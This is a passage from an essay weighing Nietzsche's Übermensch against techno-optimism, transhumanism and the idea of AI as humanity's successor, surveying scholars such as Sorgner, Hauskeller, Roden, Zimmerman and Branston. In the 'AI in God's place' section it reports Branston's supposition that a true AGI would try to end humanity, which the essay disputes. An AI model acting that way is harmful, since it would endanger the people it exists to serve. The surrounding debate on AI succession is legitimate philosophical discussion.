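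### Are the techno-optimists last men?

Nicholas Low, a philosopher of religion, thinks that Andreessen's supermen are the people Zarathustra despised. He begins with *The Birth of Tragedy*, Nietzsche's first book, which attacks the belief that knowledge can fully explain nature and cure every ill, an optimism Nietzsche traced back to Socrates. Nietzsche expected that science would reach the limits of what people can know without ending suffering, and that people who had counted on ending it would decide that life was worthless. Low sees the same optimism in Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve any material problem.

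Low finds the alternative in a later scene of *Zarathustra*, where a shepherd is choking on a black snake that has crawled into his throat. Zarathustra shouts at him to bite. The shepherd bites off the snake's head and leaps up, "no longer human", laughing as no one on earth has ever laughed. Low takes the snake to be meaningless suffering, and the shepherd to be our best glimpse of an Übermensch, someone who can suffer without holding it against life. If that is the standard, people who dream of ending suffering are last men "par excellence", and their cure for nihilism would make it worse.

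Zarathustra later gives a different account of the snake. He says he choked on his disgust with man, and especially on the thought that the small man would return eternally. This makes Andreessen look worse in one way, because he treats the last man only as an enemy to defeat, while Zarathustra has to find a way to live with the last man's return. But it also makes the scene less about pain and illness, and Low's argument depends on both.

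City Journal adds that the last man is a product of technological abundance. Andreessen wants unlimited abundance, with physical goods as cheap as pencils. He ends his list of enemies by inviting readers to join him because "the water is warm", which appeals to the same fondness for warmth that Nietzsche gives the last man.

Andreessen has a fair answer to some of this. In his manifesto he praises adventure, risk and "leaps into the unknown", and borrows the Italian Futurists' idea that beauty exists only in struggle. He says he isn't a utopian, and he thinks human wants are endless, so people would never run out of things to strive for. Low's remark that working for a tech company is the province of the last man is funny, but it's a poor argument, because people who put their savings into a company that will probably fail aren't looking for a quiet life, though they may be foolish.

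Still, Andreessen values struggle mostly because it gets rid of problems, and Low is right that Nietzsche wanted something else. In one notebook entry, Nietzsche describes the mediocre man as someone who fights bad conditions "as if they could be dispensed with", when they are as much a part of life as good ones.

Nietzsche may not have been right about that, and Low's conclusion depends on it, as Low acknowledges with an "if". Someone can want a cure for malaria without thinking that malaria makes life worthless, and can work hard for the cure while affirming a world that has malaria in it. Most people who hope that AI will cure diseases aren't last men, and if a few of them are, that doesn't make the cures less valuable. Accepting your own suffering may be admirable, but it gives you no reason to accept a sick child's.

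In his earlier essay for Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions, Low objects to Andreessen's love of mastery. He says Nietzsche saw the desire to control everything as revenge against whatever hurts and frightens us. Low wants people to be humbler about what comes next, but not to retreat into being merely human, since he thinks humanity has never been a fixed thing. Andreessen's manifesto, in which he writes that we are conquerors and apex predators, is easy to criticize on these grounds. But Low presents a gentler Nietzsche than the one found in the notebooks. In one entry, which Andreessen could cite in his own support, Nietzsche looks forward to "conquering and ruling natures" in search of material to mould, and gives Prometheus as an example.

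Low grants that Nietzsche was an accelerationist "in his own way", because he thought the only way out of nihilism was through it. This supports Land's claim to be Nietzschean more than Andreessen's, since Andreessen regards nihilism as something his opponents suffer from. In a late note, Nietzsche says his philosophy anticipates the most fundamental nihilism but doesn't stop there. He wants to pass through it and affirm the world as it is, "without subtraction, exception, or choice". Land recommends going further into nihilism, and he also says the only way forward is through. But Nietzsche expected someone to emerge from nihilism and affirm the world, and nobody does so in Land's "Meltdown".

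## Does Nietzsche's text support a machine successor?

Nietzsche scholars have argued since 2005 about whether the Übermensch resembles a technologically enhanced human. They have said much less about whether it could be a machine, but most of their arguments bear on that question too.

### The quarrel over transhumanism

The debate began when Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, briefly remarked that transhumanism and Nietzsche shared only "surface-level similarities". He thought Nietzsche wanted exceptional individuals to achieve personal growth and cultural refinement, not technological transformation. Because transhumanists care about individual liberty and everyone's welfare, he considered them at least as close to the English liberal John Stuart Mill as to Nietzsche.

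Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, argues that the similarities between Nietzsche's thought and transhumanism are fundamental. Nietzsche and the transhumanists both treat human nature as unfinished, respect science and want people to enhance themselves. Sorgner adds that Nietzsche gives people a reason to care, which the transhumanists do not. People who have given up hope of an afterlife can find meaning in being ancestors of the Übermensch.

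More (2010), in *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, went further and claimed that Nietzsche had directly influenced transhumanism. He wrote that he could say this "with complete confidence" because Nietzsche had influenced him and his own essays had helped to found the movement. His account establishes that a leading transhumanist drew on Nietzsche, but not that he read Nietzsche correctly. More acknowledges that transhumanists pick and choose among Nietzsche's ideas.

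In *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, Hauskeller (2010) sided with Bostrom. Transhumanists want long, healthy and happy lives, as most people do, whereas Nietzsche called Mill a blockhead and denied that happiness is better than suffering. More replies that transhumanism comes in several versions. A utilitarian transhumanist helps other people out of duty, while a Nietzschean one would do so out of overflowing strength. Hauskeller seems right about what most transhumanists value, and More seems right about where some of their ideas came from.

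### When the successor is a separate machine

All four writers have in mind people who change themselves or have changed descendants, and Sorgner's case for technology depends on this. In *Beyond Humanism*, Sorgner (2010) argues that genetic enhancement is much like education, since in both cases parents decide for a child too young to decide. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had objected that people can undo their upbringing but not their genes. Sorgner replies that surgeons can sometimes give hearing to a person born deaf, while hardly anyone manages to unlearn their mother tongue. Nietzsche wanted education to bring about the Übermensch, so Sorgner thinks Nietzsche would probably have accepted technology as well.

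Sorgner's analogy fits AI only in part. A company shapes a model before the model can have a say, as parents do with a child. But parents who educate or enhance a child improve a human being, while a company that trains an AI improves the AI, and the people around it stay as they were or get worse. Sifatun Noor expects them to get worse, arguing in a chapter of *Nietzsche, Critical Posthumanism, and Transhumanism* (2025), edited by Schussler, that people who let AI make their decisions lose the self-mastery that the Übermensch requires.

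Nietzsche wrote little about technology, according to More, but he did write about machines. In *The Wanderer and His Shadow* (1880), he complained, with factories in mind, that the machine is a product of the highest intellectual powers, yet tending it uses only the lower ones and gives workers no incentive to climb higher or become artists. Knoll, in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, points out that Nietzsche thought high culture needed some form of slavery and seems to have missed the possibility, already considered by Aristotle, that machines could do the slaves' work. If Nietzsche had thought of it, the obvious role for AI in his scheme would have been that of the slave.

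### Is the Übermensch a new species?

A machine can be the Übermensch only if the Übermensch need not be human. The Prologue's images of the ape and the rope give that reading some support.

Nietzsche wrote *The Antichrist* five years later, in 1888. In its third section he says that his problem "is not what should replace humanity in the order of being". He calls the human being an endpoint and asks which type of human people ought to breed and to will. He says this more valuable type has already appeared often enough, but only by luck. In the next section he calls these lucky cases "a type of overman" in relation to humanity as a whole. In *Ecce Homo* he mocks the "scholarly cattle" who had suspected him of Darwinism because he used the word "overman".

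Knoll agrees with Sorgner that Nietzsche was a precursor of transhumanism but disagrees with him here. He thinks the late passages should guide us because Nietzsche speaks in them as himself, whereas Zarathustra is a character. He also argues that Zarathustra speaks of a rope so that the crowd, which is waiting for a tightrope walker and has heard of Darwin, will understand him. This is a neat explanation, but Zarathustra repeats the image at the end of Part One, where he describes human beings as midway between animal and Übermensch. By then he is talking to his disciples, not to the crowd waiting for a tightrope walker.

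Readers who take the Übermensch to be a new species have other replies. Zarathustra says there has never yet been an Übermensch, but in *The Antichrist* Nietzsche says the higher type has appeared often. Either he changed his mind or he later used the word more loosely, as the phrase "a type of overman" suggests. Sorgner adds that Nietzsche had his own theory of evolution and disagreed with Darwin about what drives living things, which Nietzsche thought was power, not survival. Paul Loeb, a scholar of *Zarathustra*, also takes the Übermensch to be a new species, and even Knoll concedes that Nietzsche "toyed with the possibility" in *Zarathustra*. In an 1874 essay, Nietzsche had already written of a species about to pass over into a higher one, though he concluded that society should produce great individuals.

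*The Antichrist* is good evidence of what Nietzsche thought in 1888, but it doesn't settle what the earlier book means. And the idea of a new species supports a machine successor less than it seems to. In Sorgner's reconstruction, education makes the strongest people stronger until they reach the limits of what a human being can be. Then several couples among them, at about the same time, give birth to members of a new species. Sorgner bases this partly on Nietzsche's late notebooks. In one of them, under the heading "Anti-Darwin", Nietzsche says that higher types do arise but don't last. Even if Sorgner is right, his Übermensch has human parents. Loeb doesn't side with the machine-builders either. According to *AGI, All Too Human* (Branston, 2023), Loeb thinks the goals of transhumanists are closer to the last man than to the Übermensch.

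In *Nietzsche's Overhuman Is an Ideal Whereas Posthumans Will Be Real*, Bill Hibbard treats the Übermensch as a limit that human progress can approach but never reach, which avoids the question of its species. On that reading, no machine could be the Übermensch, because engineers could always build a better machine.

### Who does the overcoming?

Self-overcoming has to be one's own act. More quotes the speech in which life tells Zarathustra that it is "that which must always overcome itself". He accepts that technology can play a part in this, provided people integrate it "firmly with will and self-assertion".

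Suppose a woman gradually replaces her brain with hardware over forty years, until a computer runs her whole mind. At each step she decides what to change and then has to live as the person she has become. If she uses her new memory to master subjects she once found too hard, she seems to meet More's condition. If she simply buys courage, it is less clear that she does, because she has got rid of her fear without facing it. Still, we don't usually say that people who take pills to help them stop drinking have overcome nothing.

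David Roden, another contributor to Schussler's collection, considers an extreme form of this kind of change. He imagines a "hyperagent", which has an excellent model of its own workings and can alter any part of them. Roden assumes that no strict laws connect physical states with mental ones. If so, a hyperagent can't reliably predict what it will want or believe after an alteration, and it might delete the desires that led it to change itself. He concludes that such changes "may instrumentally eliminate the self rather than overcome it".

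Roden thinks posthumanists should leave Nietzsche behind at this point, and he doesn't mean this as a warning. He also considers whether a hyperagent is possible, since it would have to find arrangements of its parts that don't kill it. Sixty parts in sixty places can be arranged in 60! ways, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe, so it could not check them all. Roden replies that human brains also solve problems too large for exhaustive search, presumably by some quicker method. If he is right about what such changes can do, the woman with the hardware has to leave enough of herself unchanged that someone remains who has done the overcoming.

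People displaced by a company's AI have not overcome anything. The engineers may have mastered a difficult craft, but the AI surpasses them too. If the AI then improves itself, that will be its own achievement.

The best reply on the company's behalf comes from the speech that More quotes, in which life also tells Zarathustra that it would rather perish than give up its striving, and that where there is perishing, life is sacrificing itself for power. Perhaps, then, life does the overcoming, and humanity is one of the things it sheds. But if every extinction that makes room for something stronger counts as self-overcoming, even the dodo's, the idea gives nobody a reason to bring one about. Zarathustra also asks the crowd what *they* have done to overcome man, which would make no sense if life did the overcoming.

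Zarathustra's speech on marriage offers a better model, because parents do make a being who is someone else and may surpass them. He tells a young man to build beyond himself and to create a higher body, a creator, a wheel that rolls by itself. A successionist could quote this passage in support. But Zarathustra first asks whether the man has conquered himself and is master of his virtues, or whether he wants a child out of need and loneliness. A company that builds an AI because it fears its rivals will do so first would have trouble showing that it acts from self-mastery rather than need.

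### The body and the earth

In "On the Despisers of the Body", Zarathustra says that someone who is awake knows that he is entirely body, and that "soul" is only a word for something about the body. He calls the body a great reason and the mind its little tool. He ends by telling those who despise the body that they are not bridges to the Übermensch.

Hauskeller uses Nietzsche's view of the body to argue against mind uploading. People who hope to move into a computer assume that their thinking is what matters and that the body is a replaceable container for it. Hauskeller says Nietzsche considered a mind distinct from the body to be a lie that people had invented to prove their divine origin.

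A materialist can answer that a machine has a body too. Zarathustra attacks the belief that spirit can exist without matter, and an engineer who thinks minds are what certain physical systems do doesn't hold that belief. Nietzsche also didn't limit will to power to biological bodies. In Sorgner's account of his metaphysics, everything consists of centres of power that strive and interact. A robot that sensed its surroundings and had needs of its own might therefore count as embodied in Zarathustra's sense.

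A machine successor would have to have needs, though. Zarathustra says that the body creates pleasure and pain, respect and contempt, and that the mind serves these. Zimmerman quotes the neuroscientist Edward Boyden, who makes the related engineering point that intelligence isn't enough without the ability to pursue a goal doggedly against obstacles. Zimmerman suggests that Nietzsche might have called this ability will to power, and that without it a superintelligence might think of so many possibilities that it did nothing. AI agents already pursue goals through obstacles, but people chose most of those goals, and nobody knows whether anything feels good or bad to the agents.

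Keith Ansell-Pearson made a broader objection in *Viroid Life* (1997), years before Sorgner's article. As Branston reports it, he sees plans to redesign the body as a form of asceticism, a denial of the body as it is. The charge fits some transhumanists, who talk about their bodies with disgust. But as a general rule it would also apply to Nietzsche, who suffered from terrible headaches, wrote pages about diet and climate, and didn't simply accept his body as he found it.

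Zarathustra's plea to stay faithful to the earth contrasts the earth with heaven, not with other planets, so it isn't the further obstacle it appears to be for people who want to send minds to the stars. Zimmerman finds a stronger objection in the difference between struggling with oneself and gaining control over nature. He then complicates this objection by citing Martin Heidegger, who held that the will to power is the culmination of the Western drive for technological mastery. Zimmerman calls that interpretation controversial, but says nobody can deny that Nietzsche placed the quest for power at the centre of all life.

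### Dying at the right time

Transhumanists usually want to live much longer, and some want to live forever. In "On Free Death", Zarathustra says that many people die too late and a few too early, and he teaches them to die at the right time. Hauskeller adds that in *The Antichrist* Nietzsche calls personal immortality a "big lie", mainly because he thought most people were too insignificant to deserve it. Anyone who quotes him against life extension should mention that reason, which few people would want to defend.

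None of this counts against a successionist who is content to die. In the same speech Zarathustra says that whoever has a goal and an heir will want death at the right time for the sake of both. That suits someone who wants humanity to give way to AI much better than it suits Ray Kurzweil. But Zarathustra is praising a death that comes to him because he wants it, and he can't want it on behalf of eight billion other people. He also says that his heirs are his friends, who have taken up his goal. An AI would be an heir in this sense only if it cared about what we had been trying to do.

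Eternal recurrence is a harder test for everybody. More rejects it as bizarre metaphysics and says it can't be reconciled with transhumanism, because Nietzsche used it to deny progress. This is honest, but it is a lot for an admirer to reject, since More also says that Nietzsche thought recurrence inseparable from the Übermensch.

Eternal recurrence is just as hard to reconcile with a machine successor. If everything returns in the same order, no stage is final, and apes will eventually come again after AI. A person who can bear human history only because it will produce something better hasn't affirmed it. Zarathustra also struggles to affirm it, and chokes on the thought that the small man will return.

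### An AI in God's place

Tyler Branston makes the most direct attack on the idea that AGI could be the Übermensch, arguing in a thesis that AGI is its opposite. In Branston's account, Plato and Christianity taught Europeans to look for truth beyond the body and the particular place where they live. Scientists kept looking for universal truth after belief in God had faded, and they have since produced more knowledge than any person can take in. They therefore need something to vouch for that knowledge and make sense of it. AGI would do this, and because scientists would have built it, they could not refute it as they had refuted God. Nietzsche offered the Übermensch as a cure for the same loss of belief, but one that begins from the body.

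Enthusiasts' own statements offer some evidence for this. Kurzweil expects intelligence to saturate the universe until the universe wakes up, which he calls "about as close to God as I can imagine". Daniel Faggella's worthy successor would have similar authority. Branston opens with a Belgian man who, in 2023, offered a chatbot his life if it would save the climate, and then killed himself.

The thesis is much less convincing as an account of why people build AI. Companies want money, governments want power, and many researchers want to cure diseases or solve hard problems. None of these aims requires a substitute for God. Branston also claims that we could recognise a true AGI only if it immediately tried to end humanity, because it would conclude from our history that this is what we want. But an intelligent reader of that history would also see that we built hospitals, which is evidence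 that we want to live.

The Übermensch, like AGI, fills God's place, so Branston can't object to AGI merely for doing so. The difference has to be that people would ask an AGI for answers and obey it, whereas the Übermensch gives them something to work towards. An AI that people built as a goal, and never as an oracle, would escape much of the criticism.

### Could Nietzsche have come round?

Zimmerman treats the objections from death, the earth and suffering fairly, then asks, as few other scholars do, what principled objection, if any, Nietzsche would have to a clever species projecting its power into artificial offspring. Nietzsche might have worried that enhanced beings would skip the suffering that he thought ennobled people. Zimmerman replies that Nietzsche hated ascetic torments, and asks why we shouldn't find out what courage, creativity and compassion consist of in the brain and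 build them in, with artificial memories if necessary. Nietzsche might have felt contempt at first, but Zimmerman can imagine him "coming around—with an enormous laugh".

Zimmerman imagines Nietzsche admiring the danger of making something better than us without knowing whether it will be friendly, and he has some grounds for this. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche says that science would never have developed without magicians and alchemists, who promised far more than anyone could deliver and so created a thirst for forbidden powers. Zimmerman places Kurzweil in that tradition, as an heir of Renaissance thinkers who dreamed of turning humans into gods. Zimmerman himself wants the public to have a say in such a gamble, and he fears that beings who have never faced death would look on us with contempt rather than compassion. He says that Nietzsche's approval ultimately doesn't matter, and that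 appealing to him gives people "a kind of intellectual cover and panache".

Zimmerman is probably right that Nietzsche would not have objected to a machine successor on behalf of human rights, or because it is wrong to replace a species. But he could have objected to the motives of people who want one, since he habitually asked what sort of person would want a thing, and whether they wanted it out of strength or exhaustion. In a passage of *On the Genealogy of Morals* that Knoll quotes, he says that Europeans have lost their love of man and their hopes for him. "We are weary of man," he writes, and he calls this weariness nihilism. That describes anyone who wants machines to take over because people are stupid, cruel and disappointing. If Nietzsche ever accepted the idea, it would have been from an inventor without this weariness, who delights in human beings and wants to see what they can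 make.
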